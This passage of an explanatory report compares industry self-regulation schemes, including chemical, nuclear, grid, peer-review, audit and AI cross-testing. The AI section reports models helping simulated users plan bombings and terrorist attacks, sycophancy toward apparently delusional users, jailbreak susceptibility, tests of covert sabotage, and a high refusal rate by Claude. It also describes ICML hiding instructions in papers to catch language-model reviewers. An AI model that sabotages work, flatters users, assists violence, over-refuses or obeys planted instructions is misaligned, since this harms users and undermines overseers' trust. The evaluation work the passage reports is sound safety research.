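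Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants, compared with 1.12 per 100 non-member plants. The programme's benefit appears only when their model estimates how many accidents member plants would have had without it. That estimate is 4.31 per 100, nearly four times the non-member rate.

The result was significant only at the 10% level. A simpler method, which matched similar plants, estimated 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but the 69% figure depends heavily on the statistical model.

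Membership could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because the two affect profits differently. An accident can injure a company's workers, destroy its equipment and raise its insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention, and the programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Reducing routine emissions often requires expensive equipment and brings little profit, especially if no law limits those emissions.

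Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer this explanation themselves. If it is right, peer pressure led managers to do what was already in their own company's interest, but not to make real sacrifices. The accident results would then be good for workers but weak evidence that an association can solve a commons problem.

#### Outside certification

The association responded to some of the criticism. In 2002 it said it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That year it also decided that independent auditors should certify its members. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to obtain its first certificate by the end of 2007.

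King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise". Later studies offer little evidence that the programme did so. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

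Serious accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft counted only 150 in 16 years at 1,460 facilities. But the emissions study doesn't have this problem, and it also found no benefit. The auditors certified members' management practices, and a company can run a well-documented management system while emitting as much as before. The association also hadn't added a credible penalty, since it had still never expelled a member for failing to comply.

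### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities built a much more demanding system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates their plants. A separate organisation, now called the Nuclear Energy Institute, lobbies for them.

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant. He wrote that the industry was badly fragmented before 1979, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself".

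#### How the evaluations work

The spill commission described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted oil companies to learn from them. In 2011 the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers and managers from other utilities who joined just for that visit.

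The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. Its members examined maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. They then took a week or two to write and review their report. They avoided checklists, which might encourage a plant to do only what was on the list. The plant had to reply with a plan to correct any problems.

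INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president takes the utilities' chief executives (26 in 2011) into a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10–15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

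The public doesn't see the grades. INPO shares lessons with other plants through a private website, but removes the name of the plant they came from. This secrecy probably makes staff more willing to talk about mistakes. It also means outsiders have to take INPO's judgement largely on trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on money from the companies it evaluates.

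#### Insurers and the regulator

Utilities insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that charges less for plants with high INPO grades. Its representatives can read the grades at INPO's office. No utility had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover.

NEIL can also charge each member a further ten times its annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. A badly run plant therefore threatens the other utilities' money as well as their reputation.

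The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) meets four times a year with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, and tells it about serious problems at particular sites. In December 1984, INPO's evaluators began reporting widespread problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections and meetings, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little.

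The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel convened by INPO severely criticised the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The spill commission thought the episode established INPO's authority within the industry. But INPO had spent more than two years pressing the company before the regulator closed the plant, so peer pressure alone had not been enough.

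#### Has INPO made reactors safer?

American reactors have become much more reliable. The typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by 2000. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 91% in 2010. The spill commission also reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their level in the 1980s.

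It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to this. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, stationed more inspectors at plants and demanded better training. Commercial incentives changed too. In 2012 the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership had raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%.

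Utilities also have a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. An INPO executive said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Like accident prevention in the chemical industry, much of INPO's work helps a company avoid its own losses.

INPO and the NRC have also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water there. Nobody was hurt, but the corrosion had been developing for years.

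### From voluntary to compulsory rules for the power grid

FirstEnergy, which operated Davis-Besse, played a central part in another failure a year later. Utilities on the same electricity grid depend on one another even more directly than reactor owners do, since a fault in one network can black out its neighbours within minutes. In November 1965, a blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the United States and Canada. It led utilities to found a voluntary council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

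The council wrote operating policies but could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Competition reforms in the 1990s brought new companies into the industry and made cooperation less dependable. By the end of the decade, the council and many utilities were asking Congress for enforceable rules, but legislation stalled.

On 14 August 2003 three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. Its alarm software had stopped working, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. The failures spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. An American and Canadian task force found several violations of the North American Electric Reliability Council's policies. The task force's first recommendation was to make the council's standards compulsory.

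The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the electricity industry's reliability standards to become binding in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standards, which take effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. Since June 2007 companies have faced fines for violations, at first up to $1 million a day for each. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the previous year.

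North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003, but such events were rare before the law as well. Cold weather is a somewhat better test. After power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, NERC issued voluntary guidance on protecting them. Many plants froze again in a more severe storm in February 2021. About 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

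NERC then wrote mandatory cold-weather standards, which began to take effect in 2023. Federal and NERC staff found that plants performed better in the severe cold of January 2024. Texas had also passed its own law by then, and the 2024 storms were less extreme there, so the improvement can't be credited to the new standards alone. But voluntary guidance had clearly not led enough plants to prepare for the 2021 storm.

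### Does self-regulation need a threat of law?

| | Responsible Care | INPO | NERC since 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2014 | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums and reports to the regulator | Fines |
| What members learn about one another | Some information, mainly at meetings | Chief executives see every site's grade | Most penalties and the reasons for them |
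| What the public learns | Companies' own reports and, since 2005, whether they have a certificate | Very little | Most penalties, but often not the company's name in cybersecurity cases |
| State backing | None for the codes themselves | The NRC can close a plant | Federal regulators approve standards and review penalties |

The two bodies with state backing have the more impressive records, and Rees thought the backing helped explain this. He described the NRC as INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But King and Lenox note that INPO also had far fewer members than the chemical association, and that regulation limited competition among INPO's members, so they had less reason to save money at one another's expense. Because the three cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the law.

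The chemical companies also faced the threat of new laws. Congress created the Toxic Release Inventory in 1986 and greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Yet Responsible Care's members don't seem to have reduced their emissions any faster than other companies.

One likely reason is that a new law would have applied to the whole industry, so each firm could free-ride on the others' compliance with the association's code. Suppose the law would cost each of ten firms 5 units, ignoring the code saves a firm 0.7, and each firm that ignores it makes the law 4 percentage points more likely. A firm that ignores the code adds 0.2 to its own expected costs, so it comes out 0.5 ahead, while the other nine firms lose 1.8 between them.

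The NRC's power over a plant such as Peach Bottom avoids this problem because the owner of the badly run plant bears the penalty itself. A law can also require membership in an association, so that no one can escape its rules by staying out. American stockbrokers, for example, generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

The spill commission gave two examples of what can happen when the state leaves companies to regulate themselves. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly misjudged their mortgage investments. Also in 2008, a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste product that power companies had been managing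 under their own voluntary plan. The commission chose these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

Private groups, as well as the state, can enforce an association's rules. Browser makers have forced certificate authorities to follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules, and a large insurer or customer might do the same elsewhere. King thought that campaign groups could also discipline members of a scheme. But private enforcement sometimes depends on law. NEIL, for example, has much of its power over reactor owners because federal rules require them to carry property insurance.

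The three histories suggest that an association needs an outsider who can penalise individual members for breaking its rules, at least when following the rules costs more than it saves. A private gatekeeper can sometimes achieve a lot even without a threat of law, and a general threat of law may achieve little.

New reactor companies may soon provide another test. INPO membership is voluntary. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but several start-ups are hesitating. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO's efforts to persuade newcomers that they share a "social license" with the rest of the industry.

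INPO works closely with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and both helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's evaluations were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending plans to reduce NRC inspections. If that culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, weaker federal oversight could undermine it. Aalo Atomics, one of the start-ups, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors.

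## Peer review

INPO's evaluations are a form of peer review because engineers and managers from other utilities do much of the inspecting. The term more often refers to academics vetting one another's articles, but it also covers committees of scientists who decide whether a risky experiment may go ahead. Huang and Siddarth cited peer review as a success without saying which of these they meant. The three procedures supply different shared goods, and different people pay for them.

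| Procedure | What peers judge | Shared good | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication review | Finished research | A body of published work that readers have more reason to trust | Reviewers, and the universities that pay their salaries |
| Prior approval | A planned experiment | Protection from accidents, and public trust in the field | Committee members, and researchers whose work has to wait |
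| Practice inspection | How another organisation does its work | The profession's reputation | The inspected organisation, and peers who lend their staff |

Publication review is weak evidence about consortia, since most reviewers are individuals who volunteer for a journal or conference. Practice inspection is closest to what AI companies might do for one another, because organisations inspect their competitors.

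### Reviewers' time as a commons

Anyone can benefit from a well-vetted scientific literature, but qualified reviewers have limited time. Each submission takes some of that time, and the author usually pays nothing. If every paper has three authors and needs three reviews, there are enough reviews when each author writes one for every paper they co-write. An author who writes none still gets three reviews, so authors can free ride.

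Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated how much time reviewers give to journals. They assumed three reviews for each of the 4.7 million articles that journals published in 2020, plus two for each article that a journal rejected after review. This came to 21.8 million reviews, or about 131 million hours at six hours per review. The time given by reviewers in the United States was worth over $1.5 billion in salaries.

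These figures are rough. Surveys have put the average review at 5 to 8.5 hours, which would put the total between 109 million and 185 million hours. Aczel and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the total, partly because their database did not include every journal. They also noted that universities and research institutes probably bear the cost, since most reviewers do the work as part of a salaried job.

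Those employers give reviewers little credit for it, according to *The limitations to our understanding of peer review*. Moore (2025), in *Governing the scholarly AI commons*, explains that publishers increasingly earn their revenue from fees that authors pay per article, so they profit from volume while volunteers do the extra reviewing. *The political economy of academic publishing* reports a survey of Austrian social scientists in which the average respondent received about 17 requests to review in 2019 and wrote between seven and eight reviews.

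### Two committees, the same papers

The work of reviewing would be easier to justify if reviewers agreed about what deserves publication. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether they do.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the submissions, divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and had a committee from each group judge every chosen paper independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They did not tell the reviewers which papers were duplicated.

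| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement that random decisions would produce | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but mainly because both rejected most papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewing was therefore only somewhat better than a lottery.

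The 2021 disagreement rate depends somewhat on how one counts. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and excluding those raises the rate to 26.6%. Many disagreements were over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16.0% if a borderline decision counts as agreement with the adjacent verdict on the other side of the acceptance threshold.

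The results were more arbitrary when the committees were more selective. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at choosing among good ones. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 submissions for seven years and found no correlation between an accepted paper's score and how often it was cited. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more often. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the accepted papers' scores covered a narrower range, which makes a correlation harder to find.

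The evidence on ethical problems is less encouraging for anyone who wants peers to judge whether an AI model is safe. In 2021 reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Reviewers had little guidance on what to flag, so clearer criteria might have helped. A body that relied on a single team to spot a dangerous model would still take a considerable risk.

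### Compulsory reviewing and machine-written reviews

Inconsistent decisions also make the shortage of reviewers worse. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted, unchanged, by the other. Resubmitting a rejected paper elsewhere takes an author little effort, but three reviewers will then spend a total of perhaps 18 hours on it.

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Organisers can no longer find enough experienced volunteers, so several large AI conferences have introduced reciprocal reviewing, which requires a paper's authors to supply at least one reviewer. This is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because only those who contribute get their own work considered.

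The conferences have also begun to penalize careless reviewers. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers because their authors had been highly irresponsible as reviewers. NeurIPS withheld reviews from authors who had not finished reviewing other people's papers.

A rule can more easily make people submit a review than read the paper. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference and estimated that language models had written 21% of them entirely. Pangram has a commercial interest in the problem and its software makes mistakes, but many authors had already complained of long, vague reviews that cited nonexistent work.

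The organisers of another conference, ICML, found firmer evidence in 2026. They hid instructions in the papers that reviewers downloaded, telling any language model that read the file to include certain phrases in its review. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers whom the authors had supplied had broken the rule. This method catches only people who paste in a file and don't check the output, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

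Other organisers have tried to reduce demand. For 2026 the conference IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had other submissions, and said it would spend the money on reviewers. At the American wage that Aczel and colleagues used, three reviews take about $1,250 of time, so the fee covers roughly 8% of what a submission costs the reviewers' employers. It may still discourage authors from submitting papers they don't expect to succeed.

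Peer review for publication has lasted a long time, but it has depended on goodwill, which rapid growth can exhaust. This has gone furthest in AI research, where conferences are now replacing goodwill with monitoring and penalties.

### Recombinant DNA and prior approval

A review before publication comes too late if the experiment itself is dangerous. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments until they had assessed the risks, and scientists generally complied.

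In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume research on recombinant DNA. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

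The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. Researchers had to classify each planned experiment by risk, and a committee at their institution then checked the classification, the laboratory and the staff's training. A national advisory committee considered the hardest cases and advised NIH on changing the rules. From 1978 the local committees had to include people with no other connection to the institution.

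The guidelines were not a law, but an institution that ignored them could lose its NIH grants, which few academic biologists could do without. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a gene treatment on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH later imposed sanctions on him, and he lost several grants.

A company that took no NIH money had no grant to lose. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none. NIH then invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily. Many did, partly to reassure the public and partly because they thought refusing might revive the bills.

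Local governments could go further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977 that required everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the research. Biotechnology companies later settled there in large numbers, so binding rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

The experiments that the committees approved caused no known epidemic or serious public accident. NIH steadily relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards as evidence accumulated that most of this work was much safer than people had feared. The record therefore shows that scientists can agree on precautions and revise them sensibly, but not that the committees prevented a disaster, because the experiments may never have been dangerous enough to cause one.

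The scientists' agreement at Asilomar, often cited as a model of scientific self-government, became durable only after a public funder attached it to grants. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so attaching rules to public grants would miss the developers that matter most. Biology still has this gap. The executive order of May 2025 that reopened the rules on DNA screening also directed officials to plan controls on dangerous virus research that receives no federal money. The review board that Liang and colleagues have proposed for access to foundation models would likewise need some power over private developers.

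### How audit firms reviewed one another

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate. Investors rely on their work but can rarely judge it, and the company being audited pays for it. A careless audit firm can therefore attract clients who want to avoid close questioning, while damaging trust in all auditors.

In 1977, after several scandals and congressional criticism, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created a peer-review programme for firms that audited public companies. From 1990, it required members with such clients to take part. Every three years, reviewers from another firm or a professional association examined a firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. They could issue a clean opinion, a modified one that described a significant weakness, or an adverse one. The firm under review usually chose its reviewer and paid for the review.

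In *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after receiving clean peer review opinions and lost them after modified or adverse ones. The opinions should have made no difference if clients thought every firm simply praised its peers. Hilary and Lennox concluded that the opinions gave credible information about differences in audit firms' quality.

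Their method measures clients' beliefs more directly than the firms' performance. A firm with serious problems might also lose clients because of the problems themselves, rather than the review that reported them. A later study reduces this doubt. In 2009, Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel used an insurer's records on smaller audit firms and found that weaknesses in the firms' peer-review reports helped to predict malpractice claims.

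The case that the reviews were too lenient rests mainly on reviews of the largest firms. Critics pointed out that no major firm had ever failed a review by another. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had received a clean opinion from its reviewer, Deloitte & Touche. Enron had concealed debts for years in accounts that Andersen approved. Reviewers looked only at a sample of audits, so a clean opinion did not guarantee that every audit was sound, but investors could reasonably question how useful it was.

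Both assessments may be right. A small firm had many possible reviewers, who risked little by criticising it. The five largest firms had few peers with the staff to review them, and all five faced similar lawsuits and wanted to avoid new regulation. The programme's rules prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, but a firm that criticised one of the others could still expect harsh reviews from the rest.

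In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit public companies and can fine them or bar them from this work. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. No more than two of the board's five members may be certified public accountants, and fees on public companies supply most of its budget. Peer review continues for firms that audit only private organisations.

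The public board that inspects auditors has more power over bad ones than peer reviewers had, but clients appear to learn less from its published reports about which auditors are good. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year, and it gives no overall grade. In 2010 Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found that clients did not respond to the board's inspection reports as they had to the old peer-review opinions.

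### The joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's AI models. They published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). All the models had already been released, and each company switched off some external safety filters so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

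Anthropic's main method was to have a version of Claude test another AI model by inventing situations and playing the user in thousands of long simulated conversations. In one, the user was a partner at a wealth-management firm who wanted to sell risky products to a retired widow. Another Claude model scored the results, and researchers read some of the conversations.

Bowman and colleagues found no egregiously misaligned model from either company, meaning one that pursued harmful aims of its own. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help with drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of the tests. Every model except o3 had some tendency towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some eventually encouraged users who seemed to have delusions.

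OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false answers, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts.

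#### What rival developers can contribute

Developers know how foundation models work and have the money and computing power to test them at length. They also think differently from one another. Bowman and colleagues argued that no single team could explore all the useful ways to test a model, and OpenAI said Anthropic had tried unusual situations that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasise.

However, a company does not fully understand a rival's models. Anthropic's software did not preserve the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns, which probably made the models worse at a test of covert sabotage. In one of its tests, OpenAI reused prompts that people had developed to mislead its own models. Claude did well on this test, but prompts aimed at Claude's weaknesses might have produced a different result. Both companies warned against treating the figures as precise comparisons.

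Neither set of testers seems to have been especially lenient. Anthropic published disturbing examples from GPT-4.1 and also reported that its own models succeeded at covert sabotage more often than OpenAI's, though it attributed most of the gap to differences in capability. But little was at stake. The companies exchanged their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and neither could delay a release, because the models were already on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared.

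Honest reports from one exercise don't show what would happen if testing became routine. Suppose a harsh report costs the tested company 5 in profit and earns its rival 2. In a single exchange, the rival has a reason to exaggerate. If the companies expect to test each other again next year, a harsh report earns 2 now but may provoke one that costs 5. Leniency is then more profitable for any company that values next year's profit at more than 40% of this year's. The accountants' ban on mutual reviews addressed this danger, and two AI developers testing each other would be using the arrangement the accountants prohibited.

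Rivalry can also prevent testing. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* recounts that soon after the 2025 exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Still, anyone who can question a model thousands of times can use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, so developers have a commercial reason to be careful about who tests their models.

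#### Later plans for cross-testing

Researchers at both companies hoped to repeat the exercise, but Bowman and colleagues expected such joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a formal agreement before that year's security incidents. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the agreement would have been legally binding and given each company access to the other's commercial models, provided it kept none of the data. It would therefore not have covered models before their release, which was also the main limitation of the 2025 exercise.

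The reports conflict about what happened next. Rai described negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but that claim came from another outlet's summary of the coverage. None of these reports describes a signed agreement, so the 2025 exercise is the only cross-testing that both companies have confirmed.

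Ehsan suggests that legal liability would make a voluntary arrangement unstable. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing of a danger, an injured person could use the warning in court. A company that refused to take part would avoid creating that record. This explanation of why the deal failed is speculative, but the incentive is real. Testing would probably do more good if it were mandatory for every developer, because the threat of a lawsuit would then give each one a reason to act on a warning.

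#### Independent evaluators

Developers can also get expert criticism from organisations that don't compete with them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic published it that October with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Both companies agreed to give outsiders much deeper access after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and some unreleased models. A rival would be unlikely to get such access. Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei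 modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish, but it can ask METR to remove categories of information that the two have defined in advance, such as details of a model's architecture.

A reviewer that is independent of a company's competitors may still have ties to the company itself. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. For METR's work, Anthropic required evaluators to hold no Anthropic shares and take no funding from the company, a stricter rule than the accounting profession applied to its reviewers.

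Expertise is a harder problem, even for evaluators with no conflict of interest. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are often little help in predicting how a model will behave outside the tests (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Auditors, by contrast, had established accounting standards against which to judge one another's work.

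Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The commitment is voluntary. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can replace one it finds too critical.

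## Capture, exclusion and competition law

Companies that write rules together may weaken their own oversight and harm competitors and customers. Capture occurs when some members steer the rules to suit themselves. Exclusion occurs when outsiders cannot afford to meet the rules, or when the rules forbid what they sell. Collusion occurs when rivals agree to compete less, for instance by fixing prices or delaying a better product.

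Capture and exclusion often occur together, but they don't have to. Well-meaning experts can write a rule that small firms can't afford to follow, which is exclusion without capture. Exclusion isn't always wrong, because a boiler safety rule should keep out manufacturers that can't afford strong enough steel. It becomes a problem when a rule keeps out more competitors than safety requires.

### What one test costs two developers

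Suppose a consortium requires every new AI model to pass a safety test that costs $20 million, whatever the developer's size. Each developer releases one model a year and keeps 10% of its revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the test | $2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the test | $20 million | $20 million |
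| Profit after the test | $1.98 billion | −$10 million |

The test costs the large developer 1% of its profit and pushes the small one into a loss. If three such small developers close and the large one wins all their customers at the same margin, it earns an extra $30 million, which leaves it $10 million better off than without the test. It therefore has a reason to support the rule even if the test does nothing for safety.

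The consortium could exempt small developers, but their models may still be dangerous. It might be better to pay for both tests with a fee of about 0.2% of each developer's revenue. The small developer would then pay about $200,000 and the large one $39.8 million. That is nearly twice what the large developer would pay for its own test, so it may well vote against the fee.

### Hydrolevel: answering one's own question

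The best-known American case of capture in a standards body involved the boiler code of the engineers' society ASME. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller had for decades dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel supply before a boiler runs dry and explodes. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began to sell a cutoff with a time delay. In early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from McDonnell & Miller for several years.

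John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the code. James and the chairman helped write the letter, wording it to produce a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

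ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, who could reply without consulting the other members if he treated the reply as unofficial. He did so here, answering a question he had helped to write. An ASME employee signed his answer without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. The letter warned that if the cutoff had a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen were soon telling customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. The court of appeals later explained that this reasoning was wrong, because a cutoff placed high enough can wait a little and still act in time.

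Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time the subcommittee considered the complaint, James had become its chairman. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. In 1974 a newspaper article prompted ASME to investigate. It cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped to write the original letter. James revealed his role in testimony to a Senate subcommittee the next year, and Hydrolevel then sued. Before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

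The other defendants settled, leaving the question of whether ASME itself was liable. ASME argued that it should pay only if it had approved the volunteers' conduct or they had meant to benefit it. The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Five of the justices held that a standards body is liable when its representatives break antitrust law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders would reasonably take them to be speaking for it. They reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that shielding it from liability for conduct it didn't know about would encourage it to avoid finding out what they were doing.

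Justice Lewis Powell dissented. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and he thought triple damages for one fraudulent answer could cripple a non-profit organisation. The majority left some room for honest mistakes by noting that nobody in this case was challenging an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by health or safety concerns.

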